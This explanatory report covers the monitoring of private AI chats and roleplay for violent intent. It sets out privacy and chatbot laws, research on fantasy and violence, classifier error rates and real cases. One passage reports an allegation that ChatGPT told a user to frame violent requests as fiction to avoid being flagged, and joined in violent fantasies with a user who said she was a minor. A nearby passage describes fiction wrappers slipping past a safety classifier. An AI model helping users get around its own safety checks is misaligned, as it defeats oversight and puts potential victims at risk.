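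### Data protection and intimate text

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts scanning even if the company never reports anyone. A company needs a legal basis to process personal data, which for safety monitoring would usually be a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the user's interests. It must also tell users what it does with their data and collect no more than it needs. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker for failing to identify a legal basis.

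The rules are stricter for data about a person's sex life, sexual orientation, health or beliefs, which a man's chats with his AI girlfriend will often contain. Companies may process such data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak basis for monitoring because users must be free to refuse or withdraw it, and a dangerous user could do either.

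Fiction makes it harder to know when the strict rules on sensitive data apply. A romantic scene between two men may reflect the writer's own desires or have nothing to do with them. The EU's highest court has held that data can count as sensitive if someone can infer a person's sexual orientation from it. A company that scans private roleplay to learn about its users is trying to make such inferences, so it would have difficulty arguing that the text is only fiction.

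The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, and how private organisations process data about suspected crimes. Both rules favour human review before a ban or referral, though review exposes the text to another reader. A temporary EU regulation let messaging services scan voluntarily for child abuse until 3 April 2026, but it dealt with messages between people. Software scanning text was allowed to look only for patterns suggesting abuse, not to work out what the conversation was about. Judging whether a story is a murder plan requires a classifier to go well beyond detecting such patterns.

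Britain kept most of the GDPR's rules but made safety monitoring easier to justify. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 recognises preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people as legitimate interests, so companies no longer have to weigh these purposes against the user's interests. The processing must still be necessary, and sensitive data still needs a further justification.

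Canadian privacy law allows a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but the company must then inform the person the information is about, in writing and without delay. None of the companies that Cheon and colleagues studied had promised such notice. The protection is also weaker than it looks, because a company can avoid giving notice by relying on a different exception, which covers information about a crime that someone is about to commit.

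### The chatbot laws of 2025 and 2026

The newest laws mostly deal with suicide and children, and they require companies to detect certain content in private conversations but not to report it to the police. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots. Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for directing users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take measures against sexually explicit images.

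A company can hardly follow the suicide protocol without software that checks what people write, so the law compels some scanning of intimate text. From July 2027 operators must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services, but the reports may not contain personal information. Because the scanning produces a crisis line number for the user rather than evidence for a prosecutor, the state-agent problem is much smaller than with compulsory searches for crime. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives cautious companies a reason to have the software respond even to ambiguous lines.

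The act exempts video game characters that can discuss only the game and can't talk about self-harm or sexual subjects. A text game that lets players write about anything probably doesn't qualify, so a player whose character stands on a bridge may see a crisis message mid-scene. This is annoying but much less serious than a report. New York has required companion apps to have a similar suicide protocol since November 2025.

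Australia has focused on users' ages. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require providers of companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual content and material encouraging self-harm. Providers therefore have to work out which users are children. They can do this by checking ages before giving access or by studying how users write, though an age check would reveal less about the stories.

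| Jurisdiction | Can a private, purely written story be a crime? | What must a provider do? | What may it do, and within what limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Not for possession at home; sending or receiving obscene text can be, but its application to chatbots is unsettled | Report known child pornography offences, which exclude pure text; no duty to search | May disclose in emergencies; California and New York require suicide protocols for companion bots |
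| Canada | Yes, unless the author creates and keeps it alone for personal use; AI-assisted text is untested | Covered internet services must notify police of child abuse material offences, including some text | May disclose in emergencies, usually with notice to the user; Bill C-34 would add transparency duties |
| Australia | Yes, including some stories about characters who only seem to be children | Hosts and internet providers must refer known child abuse material to federal police | Companion bots must keep children from sexual content |
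| United Kingdom | Generally no, unless it gives guidance on abusing children | Reporting duty may not reach one-to-one chatbots | May monitor to prevent crime, with extra conditions for sensitive data |
| European Union | Depends on national law; EU minimum rules cover images | Hosts must report known threats to life; no general duty to monitor | Needs a legal basis, and a stronger one for data about sex life or health |

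## Whether dark fiction signals danger, and how well systems can tell

Even where the law lets a provider monitor private fiction, monitoring protects people only if dark stories help identify dangerous users. People who believe they do may be claiming that writing about murder or abuse makes a person more likely to commit it, that people who are already dangerous write such stories more often than others, or that a provider's system can pick out the few dangerous writers.

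It takes different evidence to show that writing dark fiction makes people violent, that violent people are more likely to write it, and that it can be used to identify them. Even if violent people do write more of it, most people who write it may be harmless, so flagging them all could mostly flag harmless people. There appears to be no published study of whether people who write dark fiction with an AI model are more likely to hurt someone. The available evidence is about violent thoughts, sexual fantasies and the warnings that attackers gave, and it may not apply to fiction.

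### How common violent fantasies are

Most people have probably imagined killing someone. In a 1993 survey of university students, 79% of men and 66% of women reported homicidal thoughts, according to Iowa State University's *Offenders deadly thoughts may hold answer reducing crime*. A later study found rates of 91% and 84%, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Human nature mating motives may lead to murder book theorizes* (2005). Both studies counted anyone who reported even one such thought.

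Researchers in Zurich asked 1,465 young people, at the ages of 15, 17 and 20, about a much shorter period, the past 30 days. The University of Cambridge, whose criminologist Manuel Eisner led the work, reports that about 25% of 17-year-old boys and 13% of girls that age had imagined killing someone they knew. By the age of 20, the figures had fallen to 14% and 5.5%. Mistreatment made violent fantasies of all kinds more likely. Boys of 17 who reported no mistreatment in the past year had a 56% probability of a recent violent fantasy, compared with 97% for those who reported ten kinds. For many teenagers, such a fantasy may be a reaction to bullying rather than a plan. The researchers didn't test whether the thoughts led to violence.

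Fantasies about sexual violence are common too. *Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* (Birke, Jern and colleagues, 2024) collects surveys of the general public in which between 8% and 38% of participants reported fantasies about forcing someone into sex. *The nature of women's rape fantasies* (2009) reports that 62% of 355 women undergraduates had had a rape fantasy, and 14% had one at least weekly. Treating these women's fantasies as wishes to be raped would be a serious mistake, which is a reason to be careful about treating other fantasies as plans.

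*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined the descriptions that creators write for AI roleplay characters. It found explicit links to violence in 22% of the descriptions in its popular sample and 12% in its general one. The character was more often violent towards the user than the other way round. A user may therefore be playing the kidnap victim, and a classifier that looks only for violent language could flag them as readily as someone playing the kidnapper.

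### Whether violent thoughts lead to violence

The main theory of how fantasy might cause harm is that it acts as rehearsal. Birke and colleagues explain that people store "scripts" for how to act in a situation, and that repeatedly going over a violent script may make it come to mind more easily. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which such rehearsal predicted violent behaviour among ordinary people, psychiatric inpatients and convicted offenders. The HCR-20, a risk assessment tool widely used by clinicians, includes an item on violent thoughts and fantasies.

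*The role of self-regulatory control processes in understanding aggressive ideations and behaviors* sampled people's states in everyday life and found that aggressive thoughts preceded verbal aggression. This order is better evidence of a cause than a simple correlation, but the same quarrel could produce both the thoughts and the verbal aggression. The finding is also weak evidence about murder, which is far more serious than verbal aggression.

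A thriller writer who rewrites a killing a dozen times is also rehearsing it in a sense, but she gives the act to an invented killer and may be thinking mainly about pace and suspense. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of rewriting strengthens a mental script for violence.

Even among people's own violent thoughts, the type may matter. Some people have unwanted thoughts of hurting others that horrify them, as can happen in obsessive-compulsive disorder, while others deliberately rehearse revenge. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022) note in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts* that experts assume the two have very different implications for risk, but call this assumption premature because so little research exists. A provider would have even less evidence for telling them apart, since both people might type the same sentence.

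Researchers have to follow people over time to find out how well violent thoughts predict violence. Columbia University Medical Center describes a study that followed 200 people at high risk of psychosis for two years. At the start, 56 reported violent thoughts. Eight of the 200 committed acts of violence during the study. Even if all eight had reported violent thoughts, 48 of the 56 people who did (86%) were not violent during the study.

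The result might have been worse without help, because staff treated ten more people whose thoughts had developed into plans. If all ten belonged to the group with violent thoughts and would have attacked someone without treatment, 18 of the 56 would have been dangerous. That would be a strong reason for clinicians to ask patients about violent thoughts, but a much weaker reason to scan stories, because these participants were already at elevated risk and were talking about themselves.

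The same caution applies to research on offenders. Matt DeLisi, the criminologist quoted by Iowa State University, and his colleagues found that offenders with homicidal thoughts were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes. Whether someone has already broken the law affects what can be inferred from their violent thoughts, and a provider usually doesn't know this about its users.

### What attackers disclosed beforehand

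Many attackers communicate their intent to harm a target to a third party, which threat-assessment researchers call "leakage". *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined all 170 people in a database of US mass public shootings from 1966 to 2019. The study used public records such as diaries, court transcripts and news reports, and defined a mass shooting as one in which at least four people died.

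Of the attackers studied, 79 (46.5%) had leaked their violent intent. Only 35, about 21% of all the attackers, had mentioned a shooting specifically, while the others who leaked had threatened violence in more general terms. Leakage was most common among people who attacked schools, 12 of 13 of whom had disclosed something. Two-thirds of those who leaked did so in person, often to a colleague, partner or classmate, and only ten did so online. The data end before chatbots were widely available, so they can't be used to estimate how many attackers would now confide in one.

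A story is not usually leakage, because the author isn't announcing a plan of her own. But *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes leakage from a broader category called "leaking", which includes revealing violent fantasies or an interest in similar crimes. Dark fiction could easily fall into the broader category. A provider that used it would catch some attackers who never stated a plan, but it would also flag many people who just like crime novels.

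Even a clear disclosure may come too late. According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, the man who attacked the Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 revealed his intention online only once, about a minute beforehand. A company that waited for a reviewer to read the post would have had no time to prevent the attack.

The larger problem is that studies of attackers measure how many attackers gave a warning, while a provider needs to know how many people who give a similar warning will attack. The two figures can be extremely different, because even a sign that every murderer shows is almost useless for finding one if most other people show it too. Suppose every man who commits murder has fantasised about it beforehand. If 79% of all men have had such a fantasy, as in the 1993 survey, learning that a particular man has had one raises his estimated chance of becoming a murderer by only about 27%,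 for example from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.3 in 100,000.

*Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* similarly notes that many people share the experiences and behaviour that precede mass shootings, but only a tiny fraction of them attack. Hindsight also affects which accounts people search. After an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, investigators search the attacker's accounts for warning signs, but nobody searches thousands of similar accounts whose owners hurt no one. Peterson and colleagues had no comparison group of similar people who did not attack.

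Some disclosures are still informative. Far fewer people announce a shooting at a named school than imagine killing someone, so an announcement should raise the estimated risk much more. Peterson and colleagues also found that attackers who had been in counselling had seven times the odds of leaking their plans. They interpret leakage as a cry for help and warn that an inappropriate response will discourage people from disclosing. If they are right, a provider that finds a real disclosure may do better to get the person help quickly than to close the account.

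### Sexual fantasy and offending

There are two opposing theories about fictional sexual material and child abuse. One is that the material increases arousal and makes abuse seem acceptable, leading some users to offend. The other is that it provides an outlet that makes offending less likely. Lievesley, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children*, reviewed the research and found too little data to decide between them. They think each could be true of different people, depending on factors such as antisocial personality and access to a victim.

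The best evidence that fantasy and offending are linked comes from adults. Birke and colleagues analysed a 2006 survey of 3,269 Finnish men. Men who more often imagined coercing someone into sex, or found the idea more tempting, also reported committing more sexual coercion. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other risk factors such as antisocial behaviour and high sex drive.

The link was too weak to identify individuals. The fantasy measure's correlations with the two measures of coercion were 0.19 and 0.24, so it could account for only about 3% to 6% of the variation in either. The men were surveyed only once, so the results can't show whether the fantasies came before the coercion. The men also reported what they imagined doing themselves, which may differ from what they would write for a character.

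Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, surveyed 733 people about their use of fictional sexual material depicting children and their willingness to offend. People who used the material more also expressed more willingness, but the researchers no longer found this link when they analysed several factors together. In that analysis, willingness was still higher among people with more permissive attitudes towards sex between adults and children, and lower among those with greater sexual satisfaction. The survey measured stated willingness to offend, not actual offending.

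*Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025) is a larger comparison and the closest to AI roleplay. It used anonymous answers from a darknet forum for people attracted to children, and compared 1,196 people who viewed only fictional abuse material with 1,807 who viewed both fictional and real material.

| Reported behaviour | Fictional material only | Fictional and real material |
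|---|---|---|
| Sexual talk with a fictional child, such as in roleplay or with AI | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Sexual talk with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Offline sexual contact with a real child | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |

Sexual roleplay with a fictional child was equally common in both groups, so it wouldn't have helped identify which group a person belonged to. Viewing real abuse material was a much better indicator, and file matching can often detect such material.

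These figures don't show that fictional material is safe. When asked about their inclination to have sexual contact with a child, about 21% of the fictional-only group chose an answer above the lowest. The study had no group that used neither kind of material, so the researchers couldn't test whether fiction increased or reduced the risk. People on such a forum also differ greatly from a novelist or an abuse survivor who writes one painful chapter.

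Early research on owners of childlike sex dolls is more favourable to the outlet theory. Lievesley and colleagues describe a study in which the owners expressed less inclination to abuse children than non-owners who were also attracted to children. But people with more self-control might be more likely to choose a doll.

### Fantasy and plan in the Valle case

In *United States v. Valle*, judges had to decide whether a man's violent messages were a plan or a fantasy. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, used a fetish website to discuss kidnapping, torturing and eating women he knew, including his wife. She discovered the messages and went to the FBI. In 2013 a jury convicted him of conspiring to kidnap. The trial judge overturned that verdict the following year, after Valle had spent more than a year and a half in custody. A federal appeals court upheld the judge's decision in December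 2015 by two votes to one.

To prove a conspiracy, prosecutors had to show that Valle had truly agreed with someone to kidnap a person and intended it to happen. He had chatted with 24 people. The prosecution accepted that his conversations with 21 of them were fantasy, but argued that those with the other three were real because they included details such as names, dates and methods. The appeals court found the same kinds of detail in the conversations the prosecution had accepted as fantasy.

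The judges relied heavily on what had happened outside the chats. Nobody had kidnapped anyone or tried to. The dates for the supposed kidnappings passed without the men mentioning them, and the men never met. Valle had described equipment and a remote house that he didn't own. He also withheld the women's surnames and addresses, which real accomplices would have needed.

Some evidence did suggest that Valle was planning a real crime. He had searched the internet for ways to make chloroform and looked up one of the women in a police database. He and his family had also visited another of the women during the months when he was discussing her abduction. The majority thought this evidence was at least as consistent with fantasy as with a real plan. The dissenting judge thought the jury had been entitled to reject that explanation.

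The evidence was stronger in a separate case. In 2014 a jury convicted Michael Van Hise, one of Valle's chat partners, and another man, Christopher Asch, of conspiring to kidnap. The evidence included meetings with undercover agents and equipment for a kidnapping.

A provider's reviewer would have struggled to judge Valle's messages because they named real women and discussed methods. The reviewer might have noticed that the planned kidnapping dates kept passing, but couldn't have checked whether the remote house he described existed. Many private sessions should be easier to clear, since their victims are invented and the user has no other person there to conspire with.

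The ruling also doesn't mean Valle's wife was wrong to go to the FBI. The court was deciding whether prosecutors had proved a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and a person can reasonably ask for help on much less evidence. A provider could likewise be right to worry about a user who turns out to be innocent, but the case shows how much that user may lose if the authorities treat the text as proof.

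### How well classifiers read fiction

A classifier can flag harmless fiction, as AI Dungeon's filter did, or miss a real threat presented as fiction. *GLiGuard* (2026), which tests a safety classifier, describes several misses in which users had wrapped harmful requests in elaborate fiction or roleplay. These examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often such misses happen. The paper also considers many of the test's official answers debatable, and finds the classifier's verdict of "safe" reasonable in a substantial portion of the apparent misses. A classifier's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on who decides which answers are correct.

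A system told to ignore fiction may still misread other messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a language model to label messages in chat logs. One label marked replies in which the chatbot validated a user's violent feelings, excluding fiction and roleplay. In a check of 20 messages, the model had applied this label to ten, and only three of those were correct. It was better at recognising violent thoughts expressed by users, with eight of ten correct. These samples are tiny, and the figures don't show how many of the mistakes involved fiction, but at the first label's error rate, a provider relying on it would be wrong about most of the messages it flagged.

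Language models may also react to features unrelated to danger. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared several models' judgements with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or a related word at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. The model judged one harmless reply toxic when it recommended an article to "you", but not when it used "they" instead.

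This could matter for interactive fiction, which often addresses the player directly, as in "you raise the axe". However, Yue did not find the same bias in dialogues between people and chatbots, so the result may not carry over. A provider would need to test its classifier on its own kind of fiction. Adding context might not help, because showing Haiku the comment being replied to made one of its distortions larger. The bias was also hard to notice, because a model could have it and still agree fairly well with people overall.

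Models can err in opposite directions depending on their training. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe research in which some older safety-tuned models overestimated the abuse in text, while others underestimated it. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since raters in another study they describe agreed only moderately about subtle abuse.

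None of these researchers measured how often a system flags an innocent dark story as a real plan, which is the rate a provider most needs to know. The rates for news comments can't stand in for this one, because judging whether a comment is rude is a different task from judging whether a murder is invented. Without a measured rate, the best way to see what is at stake is to try some plausible numbers.

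### What happens when real cases are rare

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users have 10 million dark-story sessions in a year, and 10 of them involve a real intent to hurt someone. A classifier catches 95% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones, which would make it very good by the standards of the measurements above.

The system catches 9.5 of the 10 real cases on average, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,990 innocent sessions, or about 10,000. That makes roughly 10,010 flags in total. Precision, the share of flags that are real, is 9.5 divided by 10,010, or about 0.1%. If the provider sent every flag straight to the police, more than 99.9% of its reports would be wrong.

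Now suppose human reviewers read every flagged session. They keep 90% of the real cases and mistakenly keep 1% of the innocent ones. About 9 real cases and 100 innocent ones remain, so about 8% of the reports are now correct. Review has cut false reports from 10,000 to 100, but strangers have read about 10,000 innocent stories, some of them probably very personal.

Whether the remaining reports are acceptable depends on what the police do with them. A one-in-twelve chance that someone intends to kill is very high, and many people would want an officer to make careful enquiries, but far fewer would accept an armed raid on all 109 homes. The nine correct reports might also prevent fewer than nine attacks, because some people who intend violence change their minds.

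The table keeps the same classifier and reviewers and changes only the base rate, from 10 real cases to 10,000.

| Real cases in 10 million sessions | Flags that are real | Reports after review (real and false) | Reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 and 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 86 and 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 855 and 100 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 8,550 and 100 | 99% |

With human review, reports become more often right than wrong at about 117 real cases, or one in 85,000 sessions. Without it, about one session in 950 would have to be a real case. Reviewers read close to 10,000 innocent stories in every row, but at higher base rates that intrusion helps find many more dangerous people.

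If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of innocent sessions instead of the assumed 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 innocent stories and would wrongly report about 1,000 of them, alongside the same nine real cases. The reviewers' assumed 1% error rate may also be optimistic, since a story realistic enough to trigger the classifier may also fool a person. And the classifier might catch far fewer than 95% of real cases if people with violent plans learned to disguise them as fiction.

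The risk also adds up over many sessions. A novelist who had one dark session every evening for a year would have about a 31% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. In practice, some novelists would probably never trigger the classifier, while others would trigger it repeatedly and might look more suspicious each time.

A provider can raise the base rate by looking only at sessions with some sign of danger outside the story, such as a user breaking off from the plot to say he has bought a gun and naming his brother. Suppose 50,000 of the 10 million sessions contain such a sign, including 8 of the 10 real cases. These sessions look more like real threats, so suppose the classifier now wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones. Reviewers would read about 1,000 innocent sessions instead of 10,000 and end up with about 7 real cases and 10 false ones. The provider would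 find two fewer dangerous people, and software would still have to scan all 10 million sessions to find the 50,000.

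## What human review has prevented, missed and exposed

No large AI company appears to publish how often its reviewers report a harmless writer or clear a dangerous one. The public record is mostly individual cases revealed by lawsuits, arrests and leaks. In the case that has put the most pressure on companies to report users, OpenAI's staff read the killer's chats eight months before she attacked.

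### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her posts. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw signs of potential real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders declined, and OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

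OpenAI confirms much of this. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that software had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered whether to refer it to police. The company did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its threshold required. British Columbia's government, which is suing OpenAI, alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that OpenAI's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested the allegation. The leaders may have had to settle a difficult question on which employees disagreed, or they may have overruled a clear recommendation from the people whose job was to judge such cases.

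Either way, the software had flagged the account, and a better classifier would not have changed the decision in June. Supporters of human review can fairly say that it picked out one account from a huge number and that the failure came afterwards. But the company read a young person's private chats and then did nothing that would protect anyone outside ChatGPT.

The effect of a call to the police is less certain. The province's lawyers wrote that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Local police had already visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, The Wall Street Journal reported. An officer who received a report from OpenAI could have combined it with this history, which the company's reviewers presumably didn't have. But police who knew the history had not prevented the attack, and a visit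 in June might have had little effect by February. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, whether state systems failed, how the attacker got her weapons, and access to mental health care, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

The ban didn't stop the user from opening a second account, and OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban didn't detect her. O'Leary writes that the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. It is still unknown whether OpenAI's software flagged the second account. If it didn't, the company needs better detection, but if it did and a reviewer dismissed the flag, the company made a second mistake of judgement.

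### Whether the Tumbler Ridge chats were fiction

News reports describe the June 2025 text as "scenarios", which could mean stories, hypothetical questions or daydreams. The fullest report comes from Mark Follman of the US magazine Mother Jones, who says he reviewed significant portions of the user's ChatGPT history. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman found long violent fantasies about mass killings, discussions of firearms and explosives, and talk of becoming notorious in the user's two accounts. The user had also uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. Follman also says ChatGPT itself had suggested presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical to avoid another flag.

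The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that Mother Jones didn't disclose its sources and that OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions. A second Mother Jones report, summarised in Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026), alleges that the chatbot also took part in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

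If these accounts are accurate, some of the text looked like fiction, but nothing reported so far suggests that the user was trying to write a story for its own sake. A reviewer would have learned very little from the fictional label, since an honest novelist would use the same one. The discussions of real weapons and the wish for notoriety, both outside the scenarios, were more useful signs. A reviewer has to read well beyond the flagged passage to find such signs.

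On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material about making weapons and explosives, so outsiders may soon be able to judge them for themselves. The Canadian Press's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a central issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues." ChatGPT allegedly went along with her requests for violent sexualised fantasies. A refusal might have helped even if nobody called the police.

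### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI says that under its newer, more flexible criteria, it would refer the June 2025 account to police if it found the account today. In the letter, O'Leary also promises better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds at which the software flags violent activity.

In the letter, dated 16 days after the attack, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began consulting outside experts on the criteria "several months ago". The company may have been rethinking its threshold while the attacker was using her second account. O'Leary doesn't mention whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Doing so would have required no new scanning, because reviewers had already read the flagged chats.

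OpenAI could show how many other people its new criteria cover by applying them to every account it banned for violent content in 2025 and publishing the number it would now refer to police. Thirty referrals would be a modest change, but with 5,000, police would have had to work out which people were dangerous when nearly all of them have presumably hurt nobody.

### The Florida woman and her "diary"

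By late 2026 companies were more willing to call the police, or at least more of their calls had become public. On 26 September the Florida woman who reportedly used Claude as a diary allegedly typed that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning, according to the arrest report described by Tech Times UK, she mentioned getting a new gun and wrote of a "last chance". By the same account, Anthropic's reviewers reported the messages to police. Deputies detained her at home without incident.

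The arrest and the charge of making a written threat of violence are public, but Anthropic hadn't confirmed its role when the story appeared in October. The remark about a diary comes from the sheriff, whose office was the alleged target. No conviction has been reported so far.

If the quotations are accurate, referral is easy to defend, since waiting for more evidence could have taken too long. She allegedly named a real place, stated her own intention, and wrote about a gun. Nothing in the reports suggests she was writing a story.

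The criminal charge is harder to justify than the warning. Florida's law on written threats applies when someone sends or transmits a threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." The woman apparently didn't expect anyone to view hers. Prosecutors could argue that the law applies because Anthropic's reviewers were able to read the chat. On that reading, monitoring helps make the words criminal by supplying a possible reader. The law probably wouldn't cover a threat in a paper diary. The police can check on someone without charging her, and Cheon and colleagues proposed separate approval by a judge for cases like this one.

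### The man from Katzrin

The Israeli case has stronger evidence from outside the chat. Police received information that a 41-year-old man from Katzrin had expressed a credible intention to harm his wife while using an AI app. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli man indicted after asking AI chatbot how to kill wife*, he allegedly asked how to deprive her of her freedom without bloodshed and threatened to use a firearm otherwise. He then reportedly asked the app to delete the conversation.

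Officers arrested him and seized a gun he owned legally. His wife told investigators that he had directly threatened to murder her. Courts extended his detention several times, and on 29 November 2026 prosecutors indicted him on two counts of making threats. These are allegations, and he isn't charged with attempting to kill anyone.

Reports disagree about which company was involved. Zman Yisrael's commentary *הצ'אטבוט שלכם הוא בכלל משת"פ של הרגולטור* (2026) cites the indictment and names Claude. Israelinfo's *Житель Кацрина обсуждал с ChatGPT убийство жены и был арестован* names ChatGPT. Police attributed the alert to an "international" body, from which Israelinfo infers that OpenAI sent it. Police have not explained how the conversation reached them. It is therefore too early to count the case as a success for any one company's reviewers, or even to be sure that a human reviewer read the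 chat before police did.

The alert still seems to have been useful. It led police to a woman who said her husband had threatened her life, and they took a gun from him. Her statement also let them check the chat against real events, which a company's reviewer can rarely do.

Both cases are weak evidence of how well reviewers handle fiction, because both people allegedly wrote about themselves and real targets, and neither seems to have invented a character. The arrests make it plausible that a company can recognise a plain threat and report it to the police in time to matter. They don't establish that a reviewer could tell the Florida woman's messages from a chapter in which a narrator plans to attack a sheriff's office. The best evidence would be realistic stories that reviewers read and correctly dismissed, but companies don't publish their dismissals.

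### What happens to harmless material

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor. Google Flagged Him as a Criminal* (2022), by Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, describes a well-documented mistake by human reviewers. In 2021, a San Francisco father photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the images, a person at the company reviewed them, and Google closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and found that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, which had held his email, contacts and family photographs.

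The reviewer had looked at the pictures without knowing that the nurse had asked for them. A reviewer of a story can similarly lack context if the author has discussed the plot with her editor but not with the model. The father's case also suggests that appeals may not correct such mistakes, because the company did not change its decision even after the police had cleared him.

Many American schools pay a company called Gaggle to scan what pupils write on school accounts. Gaggle's staff screen the flagged text and alert the school if they think it is serious. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework.

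About one alert in three was therefore worth the officials' attention. That is much higher than the 8% in the worked example of murder plans, but Gaggle also looks for self-harm and bullying, which are far more common. Homework also differs from a private companion chat because pupils know a teacher will read it.

### Leaks of private chats and roleplay

Monitoring can create a new collection of sensitive text that somebody then has to protect. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press requested records about Gaggle from schools in Vancouver, Washington, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents. These included poems and excerpts from roleplay with AI chatbots, and anyone with the link could read them without a password. Software had selected the documents because they looked sensitive, which made the leak worse than a leak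 of ordinary schoolwork. The contractor's leak of AI Dungeon stories in 2021 had a similar origin.

The largest known leaks of companion chats came from poor security and had no obvious connection with human review. In 2024 a hacker took about 1.9 million email addresses from Muah.AI, a site for sexual companions, along with prompts that users had written to create their characters, according to 404 Media and the breach-tracking service Have I Been Pwned. Some addresses contained people's real names. Many prompts were sexual, and some described child abuse.

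In 2025 the news site Cybernews found an unprotected server belonging to the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The server exposed about 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from roughly 400,000 users. The company had a privacy policy, but anyone who found the server could read messages as they passed through it.

Text can leak even without accounts. The security firm UpGuard (2025) looked for badly configured servers running open models and collected about 1,000 prompts from them in 24 hours. It identified 108 roleplay scenarios, five of which involved children, but couldn't connect the text to individuals. A leaked fantasy is much less dangerous to its author without a name attached, so companies that keep prompts have a good reason to separate them from accounts.

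These leaks support arguments for both monitoring and privacy. The Muah.AI data contained material that child protection bodies would want someone to investigate. It also contained the adult fantasies of people who had done nothing illegal, which their employers or relatives could now find. A company that neither scans nor secures its chats loses any protection monitoring could offer and still exposes its users. Banning human review would not have prevented the hack, but storing less text linked to users' email addresses would have limited the damage.

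### The people who do the reading

Review can also harm the reviewers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic* (2023), Billy Perrigo of Time reported on labellers employed by Sama, a contractor in Nairobi. From late 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, some of which depicted child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Employees said they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

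One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after reading a sexual scene involving an animal and a child. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. Sama said it offered counselling, but the workers considered it inadequate. Sama ended the contract in early 2022, months ahead of schedule.

Much of this text seems to have come from the internet rather than from private sessions, and the workers were labelling examples so that software could learn to recognise abuse, not deciding whom to report. Output filters can therefore depend on human readers too, and a company that promises never to open its users' stories may still have paid someone to read thousands of equally disturbing passages before its filter went live. Once the filter works, though, nobody has to read each new scene it blocks, whereas under human review someone has to read every scene that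 is flagged.

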